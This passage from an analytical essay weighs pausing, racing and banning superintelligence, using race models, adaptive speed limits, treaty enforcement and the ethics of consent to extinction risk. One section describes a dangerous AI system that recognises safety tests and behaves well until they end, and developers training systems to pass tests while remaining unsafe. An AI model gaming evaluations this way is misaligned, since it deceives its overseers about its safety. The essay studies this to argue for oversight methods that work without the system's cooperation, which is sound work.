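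If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, nobody can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, a lab can keep them by spending a year on safety and then resuming development at its original pace. At exactly 69%, this plan leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan could not determine whether both promises can be kept if the figure is between 57% and 69%.

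These figures are based on the forecasters' judgments, not on measurements, and they leave out deaths from ageing. They do show that a government can't responsibly promise both a short pause and a low risk without evidence about how productive safety research is.

### Tests that a dangerous system can pass

Bostrom's testing model adds a way to learn how dangerous a system is. When AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails the test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 95% risk nearly always fails and one with a 5% risk nearly always passes.

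These tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but are poor at finer distinctions. A system with a 5% risk is 19 times as likely to pass a single test as one with a 95% risk. But a system with a 10% risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20% risk, so people would need many passes to tell those two apart.

The best plan is then to let the results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance. People launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. They typically launch within a year or two unless the system started out very risky.

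Passing a safety test is weaker evidence, however, if a dangerous system can recognize the test and behave well until it is over. If researchers ran Bostrom's test as soon as AGI existed, a pass would lower the average estimated risk from 50% to about 20%. But if systems with a risk of 80% or more could pass nine times out of ten, a pass would lower it only to 49%.

Relying on such a test could be worse than having none. People who trusted it would see a pass, conclude that the risk was 20%, and perhaps launch early when the risk was actually 49%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, since the system could pass them in the same way. Researchers would need methods that don't depend on the system's cooperation, such as examining its internal workings, and they would have to show that those methods work on systems more capable than any they had checked.

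A conditional ban has the same problem. If the ban ends once a system passes certain tests, developers will have a strong incentive to train systems to pass them, and a system trained this way may still be unsafe.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied the related question of how fast a society should adopt a new technology whose dangers it doesn't yet understand. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that speeds up economic growth but might lead to a disaster. If disaster strikes, some industries can't switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it will never come, so they should adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later.

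In the paper's main example, the chance that the new technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the new technology then cannot stop using it. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

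In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should, surprisingly, spread more slowly. They assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes being stuck with the technology worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits.

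Their model assumes that people learn about a technology's risk just as fast when nobody uses it as when everybody does, which fits superintelligence badly. In the model, forty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 3%, even if nobody had adopted the technology. But if nobody had built superintelligence, we would learn almost nothing about its safety from forty years without a catastrophe.

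Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that assumption. He compares learning in a laboratory, which needs no adoption, with learning by use, which reveals harm only if people adopt the technology. His results also depend on whether people can reverse their decision and whether they are optimistic, meaning they would adopt the technology even without learning anything.

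| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| Learning in the laboratory | No effect | Slower if optimistic, no effect if pessimistic |

A simple version has two equal periods and a technology that brings a benefit of 1 in each but might do harm of 4. Without learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can try it for one period and then abandon it, they should accept a chance of up to 40%, because a harmless technology will bring its benefit again in the second period. If they can't abandon it, they should be more careful. At a 20% chance of harm, they should adopt only about two-thirds of it at first.

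Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, and his argument for speed is sound for those. It doesn't apply to launching a superintelligence, because the first sign of harm might be the catastrophe itself. The argument still supports using and studying weaker AI, provided that what people learn from it also holds for stronger systems.

### A speed limit that follows the evidence

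People will probably learn both as time passes and as they scale up AI, and the companies building it will know more than the governments regulating it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do in that case. In their model, a firm learns in both ways as it scales up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm may also care too little about harm to others, or stand to gain too much from success.

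They prove that the regulator should cap how far the firm may go and move the cap as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. If the firm goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and a danger that worries the firm should worry everyone else even more. No other kind of rule guarantees society a better result across everything the firm might know or want.

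An adaptive cap is also the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one later. This is an advantage over a fixed 15-year ban, which a government might want to drop after good news in the third year or extend after bad news in the fourteenth. An adaptive cap may also make a ban less likely to become hard to lift, since the regulator plans from the start to respond to evidence.

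Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider research that can make a dangerous technology safe. They assume that this is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology has reached a large scale, so going slowly early on gives researchers more time while the problem is still manageable. Bostrom assumes nearly the opposite, that most of the safety progress comes once the system exists. The timing of a pause depends more on which assumption is right than on any other parameter in these models, and research on today's AI can provide only indirect evidence about it.

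The proof also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous. Someone who thinks no such probability exists can't calculate where to set the cap. They could still require the cap to stay until specific evidence arrives, but they would have to decide how much evidence is enough without knowing how much risk would remain.

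## The risk that others build it anyway

In most of the models so far, a single decision-maker controls whether superintelligence exists. In practice, if one company or country abstains, a rival may build it instead. Some of the people who fear AI most give this as their reason for building it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization, joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

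Whether this justifies building depends on three probabilities:

- *p*: the risk of catastrophe if we build superintelligence
- *p*′: the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it
- *q*: the chance that a rival builds it after we abstain

Abstaining carries a risk of *q* × *p*′, so building lowers the total risk only if

*p* < *q* × *p*′

If our risk is 10% and the rival's is 20%, building lowers the total risk only if *q*, the probability that the rival builds, exceeds 50%. If hurrying to stay ahead raises our risk to 15%, *q* must exceed 75%. If it raises our risk to 20%, building can't lower the total risk, even if the rival is certain to build.

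The condition also assumes that our launch would stop the rival's. Suppose our launch carries a 10% risk and, if it goes safely, the rival still has a 50% chance of launching at a 20% risk. The total risk from building is then 10% + 90% × 50% × 20%, or 19%, and *q* must exceed 95% for the condition to hold. A superintelligence might be able to stop every rival, but a rival who expected that would have a strong reason to attack first.

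### Adding the benefits

If a rival succeeds, people get the cures anyway. Counting the benefits as well as the risk, building is the better choice if

*p* < *q* × *p*′ + (1 − *q*) × *p*\*

where *p*\* is the break-even risk when there is no rival. The threshold is an average of the rival's risk and the original break-even risk, weighted by how likely the rival is to build. The table gives the highest risk we should accept if the rival's risk is 20%.

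| Chance that a rival builds | Only the risk counts | Success brings wealth (Jones, risk aversion of 2) | Success means 60 years of life | Success means 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 33% | 97% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 27% | 59% |
| 90% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A likely rival makes cautious people more willing to build and enthusiasts less willing. Someone who hopes for 1,400 years of life should accept a risk of up to 97% if nobody else would build. If a rival is 90% likely to build, that limit falls to 28%, because the person could probably get the same cures from the rival at a 20% risk. This assumes that the rival would finish about as soon and that people don't care who wins, though governments care a great deal.

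### Why the argument fails for everyone together

Suppose five companies each put the risk from building superintelligence themselves at 10% and the risk from another company building it at 20%. Each is nearly certain that at least one of the other four will build it, so each concludes that it should build it too. But if all five abstained, *q*, the probability that someone else builds it, would fall to zero unless a sixth company stepped in. Each company treats the others' behavior as fixed, although together they determine it.

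The companies also can't all be right that they are safer than the rest. If each carries a 15% risk, a company doesn't reduce that risk by building superintelligence to keep the others from winning.

Acting on the argument can also raise both *p* and *q*. A company in a hurry has less time for safety, which raises *p*. Its hurry also raises *q*, because rivals learn from its work and investors fund them to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That figure comes from fitting the model to forecasters' judgments, not from measurement. If it is even roughly right, a leader that races for years and then considers stopping will face a rival whose progress came largely from the leader's own discoveries.

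In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on tools for a coordinated slowdown.

### What the race models find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the founding model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, teams compete to build AI first, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they found that competition makes disaster more likely, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the risk further. Having more competitors probably raises it too.

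*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else.

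In this model, giving every firm more money always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to two countries that each either race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses is slower but perfectly safe, and it can still win. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries.

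If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/*σ*</sup>) × *R* − 1

If the rival races, the country should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e<sup>0.15/*σ*</sup> − 1) × *R* − 1

*R* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries act alike, and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. The two conditions produce four possible "worlds":

- *Preemption*: both countries race.
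- *Trust*: each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, and the country behind races to overtake it.
- *Safe Harmony*: both pause, whatever they expect.

For evenly matched countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

| | Preemption if *C* is below | Trust if *C* is between | Safe Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
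| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the winner-takes-all case, losing without a catastrophe is worth zero. A government should therefore pause alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Most governments would presumably rate human extinction much worse than that, so if they believed the 15% figure, they would be in at least the Trust world, where diplomacy can work.

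A lead makes agreement harder in one respect. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other settings as in the top row. The leader should then pause, even against a racing rival, once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The country behind should keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader should pause even though its rival should keep racing.

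The model may make a pause look better than it is, because it assumes that a country that pauses and then wins builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. People who doubt that anyone can show superintelligence to be safe have no reason to accept this assumption. The model is still a good answer to the claim that self-interest always favors racing. The optimism about politics has weaker support, mainly from opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024.

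### The case against a national race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race with China. One danger is losing the race. Another is war, because each country might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Countries might also hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a likely flashpoint. The worst danger is that neither country wins because hurried developers lose control of what they build.

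In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned the assumption behind racing, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because spies, for example, might steal the technology and erase the lead. They also argued that cooperation could bring most of the benefits expected from racing at much lower risk.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he wrote that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead for extra alignment work at the critical moment and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

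Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or have its government overthrown without intolerable losses. The American government would have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

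These are strong objections to racing for dominance, but they are weaker against the modest version of Aschenbrenner's point, that a developer with no lead can't slow down without falling behind.

The two sides also disagree about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd for a government in a race. Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence is evidence that China is racing. Even if China isn't racing today, it might still build superintelligence at its own pace, and *q* depends on what it would do after the United States stopped.

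The argument against racing can hold even when *q* is high. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% for us and 20% for the rival, racing lowers the overall risk only if *q* exceeds 75%. If racing also added a two-point risk of a war as bad as the catastrophe, *q* would have to exceed 85%.

A country can also reduce the danger from its rivals without building anything. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment research in the same way, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. If sharing lowered the rival's risk from 20% to 12%, a developer with a 10% risk of its own could justify building only if *q* exceeded 83%.

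### How much one company can slow down

How long a developer can pause alone depends on its lead. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A year earlier, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

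Gan argues that a pause can last longer than the lead, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the ratio of the time it needs to catch up to the original lead is

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the amount of progress it gets from copying, divided by the amount from its own research, when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause.

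In Gan's example, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers that to 29%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower keeps building until it finishes too, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

Some domestic safety rules increase global risk when a rival is racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65% if there is no rival. With a rival, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

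In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

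On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Both decisions are a real sacrifice because competitors are only a few months behind.

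However, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Gan inferred in his earlier paper that a month of safety research removes about 8% of later danger. At that rate, 2 to 3 extra days would remove less than 1%, so the 100 employees may well matter more than the delay.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both waits through the AI Futures Project's latest model. In that model, the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous frontier model, which is nearly as good. At Gan's rate, 126 days of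 safety research would remove about 30% of later danger. That reduction is worth having, but 126 days is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h when the driver should stop.

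Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

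Amodei mostly takes a high *q* as given, while Lifland thinks negotiators might lower it. Lifland's order seems better, provided the pause before talks is shorter than the lead. The United States would lose some months if negotiations failed, but without trying them it would never learn whether *q* had to be high.

### How long an agreement can last

Gan finds that mutual pauses are far more effective than unilateral ones. In his example, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe to 7%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. If only the first country pauses for 24 months and the second continues, the risk is still 79%.

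For an agreement to hold, each country has to be able to catch the other cheating. In Gan's model, a country gets 2.5 units of value if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly advances undetected, and 1 if both race, which is also what happens if it is caught. Cheating therefore has no higher expected value than keeping the agreement once the chance of being caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

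The chance of catching a cheating country in time depends on how intensively inspectors look and how long they have before it overtakes the other. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to pass the paused leader. But both countries keep adding computing power, so a follower that starts cheating after 24 months needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors then have to find violations about twice as fast, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

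| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Restarting takes the other country two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never holds |

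Gan chose the values and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The game also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level of AI first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the table implies.

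The pattern is more believable than the dates, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a long ban. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for instance, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long probably needs monitoring that gets cheaper or quicker every year, or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### Enforcing a ban

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, five of which bear directly on enforcement: evasion, militarization, surveillance, stored-up computing power and permanence. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty addresses most of these five.

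A ban might drive development underground or to less scrupulous countries. The proposed agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections, and could respond to violations with sanctions or by disrupting the project. Such enforcement is plausible for now, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. It will become less plausible as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. The agreement would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, but its drafters concede that advances in AI could still weaken it.

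A national ban with an exemption for security could push AI into military laboratories, with more secrecy and less oversight. Bostrom accepts that an international ban with good verification might avoid this. But foreign inspectors would then enter sensitive facilities, and the drafters admit that secrets could leak.

Bostrom fears that a strong enforcement system could push the world toward totalitarianism. The 16-chip limit would not affect ordinary computers, but governments would have to monitor what scientists work on to enforce the research restrictions. The drafters acknowledge some risk of authoritarianism but think it is smaller than the risk on the current path, where a few people could use AI to seize power. They may be right, though neither side has much evidence for its view.

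The treaty only partly prevents the dangerous leap that could follow a ban. It restricts work on better algorithms but lets people keep using chips to run existing models, so the stock of computing power can keep growing. In Gan's model, that growth also shortens the time available to catch cheats. Capping chip production would help with both problems, but people would lose more of the benefits of ordinary AI.

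A pause by one leading company ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which is why Bostrom finds it relatively attractive. A tightly enforced global ban would not end this way, because nobody could continue development. Enforcement that makes evasion less likely therefore also makes the ban more likely to become permanent.

A ban can reduce the total risk even if some people evade it. Suppose building superintelligence ourselves carries a 10% risk. If we simply abstain, a rival builds it with 90% probability and a 20% risk, for a total of 18%. A treaty lowers the chance that anyone builds it to 20%, but those who evade the treaty work in secret and carelessly, at a 40% risk. The total is then 8%, which is lower than if we built it ourselves. If the evaders' risk were 60%, the total would be 12%, and building it ourselves would be slightly safer than the ban.

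Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart, so that a pause ends before cheating becomes too tempting. This would also prevent the pause from becoming permanent by accident. But the pause would then end on schedule, whether or not the conditions for lifting it had been met.

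## Who bears the risk and who may accept it

A government could correctly identify the choice with the best expected results and still have no right to impose it on everyone else. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life.

Some people can also lose life expectancy even when the total rises. Suppose three people have 5, 60 and 65 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would give each of them 80 more years instead. At a 30% risk of extinction, building it raises their combined life expectancy from 130 years to 168. But the person with 5 years left gains 51 years, while the other two lose 4 and 9. If success gave each of them 1,400 years, all three would gain, but someone would still be risking their lives without asking them.

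### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has: nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked the passengers.

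The example doesn't show much about consent, because jumping the gap to save five minutes is a terrible bet whether or not the driver asks the passengers. Suppose instead that one passenger is bleeding badly and the hospital is across the bridge. A 1% risk might then be well worth taking, but the driver should still ask the others.

Häggström finds one close precedent, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then. They were also working in wartime secrecy and could hardly have asked the public, whereas AI companies announce their plans.

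### From everyone's consent to a majority's

In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand the risks and can say no. Häggström concludes that this standard doesn't fit AI. If everyone had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, including many that made the world rich. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it would be wrong to call a process informed consent if individuals couldn't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

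No institution can hold a worldwide vote on whether to accept the risk of superintelligence, and many people live under governments that don't hold free elections. The Statement on Superintelligence calls only for "strong public buy-in", which is easier to meet because it is vaguer.

Even if 60% of the world agreed to build superintelligence, 3.3 billion people would face the risk without having agreed to it. Democracies let majorities impose some risks, for example by building nuclear power plants, but they also protect some rights from majority votes, and the right not to be killed is an obvious candidate. The best defense of majority consent is that every option leaves somebody badly off, so unanimity is impossible. Even under majority rule, children would have no vote, though they have the most years to lose, and future people can't consent.

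Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter" proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which is the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson's own is 2%, because he hopes AI might save humanity from other dangers. If everyone voted according to their own limit, a majority would approve building only when the risk was below the median limit. In the three-person example, the selfish limits are 94%, 25% and 19%, so a majority would refuse any risk above 25%, although building would increase the total at any risk up to 46%.

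Small risks add up over a series of models, so voters would have to consent to the total risk rather than to each model's risk separately.

### Why everyday risks need no permission

People constantly endanger one another without asking. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker points out that a driver might run somebody over and a person with the flu might pass it on in conversation. He concludes that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself. He says that anyone who replies that the numbers are different for AI has already agreed to judge the matter by its consequences.

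Häggström accepts the first point. He would not object to a traffic maneuver with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of killing him, and he notes that crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. But Decker's second point doesn't follow. The size of a risk can determine when someone has to ask permission, which is why a doctor needs a patient's consent to operate but not to brush past them in a corridor. It need not determine whether the gamble is a good one.

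Superintelligence differs from traffic in several ways that make permission more important:

- **Size.** At the death rate in 2025, a 10% risk of extinction is as dangerous to the average person as about 13 years of ordinary life.
- **Reciprocity.** Drivers endanger each other, and all of them get to drive. Hardly anyone outside a few companies could impose a comparable risk in return.
- **Irreversibility.** After a fatal crash, a court can punish the driver and a city can redesign the road. After extinction, nobody can do either.
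- **No exit.** People who fear flying can take the train, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons share most of these features, and the countries that have them never asked the rest of the world for consent. That is a poor precedent, since many people think those countries had no right to impose the danger.

Decker argues more convincingly that the people at risk would also benefit. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Doctors rely on this kind of guess when a patient is unconscious, but most of humanity could answer, so guessing is no substitute for asking them.

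### Those who would die under a ban

Someone with six months to live can object that a ban takes away their only chance of survival, and that nobody asked them either. Governments enforcing a ban would be stopping other people from trying to help, not just declining to help themselves. In the earlier worked example, a one-year delay leads to about 34 million more deaths if superintelligence is safe. If everyone facing a grave loss had a veto, the dying could veto the ban and others could veto the launch. Requiring unanimous consent therefore prohibits building superintelligence only if not building it counts as the default.

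There is a good reason to forgo superintelligence by default when its safety cannot be shown. Dying patients may risk their own lives, for example by taking an experimental drug, but building a superintelligence to save them would risk everyone else's lives too. A claim to be rescued doesn't normally include a right to endanger everybody else. An ambulance may run a red light, but not if doing so carries a 10% risk of killing everyone in the city. Many people also think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, though a strict utilitarian would disagree.

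Voters can also reconsider a ban every few years, which they couldn't do after a fatal launch. That doesn't help people who die while the ban is in force. They have a weaker complaint than people killed by a launch they refused, but it is strong enough to give them a say in the decision. Whoever imposes the ban also owes them something, and should at least fund research on ageing and give the dying earlier access to experimental treatments.

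### Consenting to an unknown risk

Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug give informed consent after doctors tell them what researchers know and don't know, even though nobody knows how likely the drug is to harm them. People could consent to superintelligence in the same way if they understood how widely the published estimates of its risk differ and that nobody can currently show which is right.

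Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, people could not withdraw from the risks of superintelligence. The companies that know the most about their systems would also profit from a vote to proceed, so voters would need information from other sources. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Such evidence would make consent much easier to obtain.

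Voters could instead agree to a limit, for example approving superintelligence only if independent experts put the risk below 1%. This would make the choice clearer, but uncertainty would remain because voters would have to trust the experts' estimate.

### What the old, the sick and the poor stand to gain

Bostrom's timing formula uses an average death rate, but people who expect to die soon have much less reason to wait. The table applies the formula to people with different numbers of years left, assuming that success means 1,400 years of life and that the risk falls by 10% a year.

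| Years left without superintelligence | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None | None |
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | None | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

The table understates the conflict between generations because it assumes that each person's risk of dying stays constant. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has only about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. That person would therefore lose very little by waiting a decade, while most 85-year-olds would die before the decade ended.

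Bostrom thinks the best launch date comes earlier under prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live long enough to see the risk fall. In the three-person example, counting each year of the oldest person's life double would raise the break-even risk from 46% to 58%.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are younger but have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their life expectancy is shorter, so their youth does not give them more reason to wait.

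The old have already had more life than the young, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old's claim to the drug is no stronger, so the years people have already had shouldn't count against them. This is persuasive when both people would otherwise die at the same age. But it gives little guidance when an 80-year-old is competing with a 20-year-old who would otherwise die at 30, and many people would favor the 20-year-old.

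In such cases, Bostrom prefers to measure the total length of a life. If medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, then in rich countries, people now around 80 have the shortest total life expectancy. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then still favor an earlier launch there, though he finds the answer less clear for poor countries, where many infants die.

The view that a life is full at about 70 would reverse the conclusion. If the three people in the example are 80, 25 and 20, and years after 70 count for nothing, the oldest has nothing to gain or lose, and the other two would reach 70 anyway. No risk would be acceptable unless superintelligence made their earlier years better. Bostrom agrees that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but he rejects it for the reasons given earlier. The hospital study he cites also found that relatives and others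 deciding for elderly patients underestimated how much those patients wanted to keep their remaining time, which is a reason not to decide for the old, whether to accept the risk or to refuse it.

Jones finds that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra money improves their lives more. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, his formula implies that an American who consumes $40,000 a year should start using the AI if the yearly risk of extinction is below 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes $20,000 and 0.8% for someone who consumes $80,000.

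These limits assume that everyone's income grows equally fast. If the poorer person's income grew by only 4% a year, their limit would fall from 4% to 1.6%, slightly below the average American's. The Pew Research Center found in a June 2026 survey that US adults expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. If they are right, the poor would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller share of the gains.

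It is also troubling to use people's poverty to justify endangering them. Someone may accept a dangerous job because they have no other way to feed their children, but that is a better reason to help them than to offer more dangerous jobs.

The argument's largest gap is that nobody has asked these groups whether they want to take the risk. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests. An old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and others may doubt that the cures will come. But these are reasons to ask people rather than infer their consent from a formula.

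Pollsters have surveyed people in poorer countries, but on other questions. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, including in Kenya, Nigeria and India, and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

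### What the public says it wants

In a poll of 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

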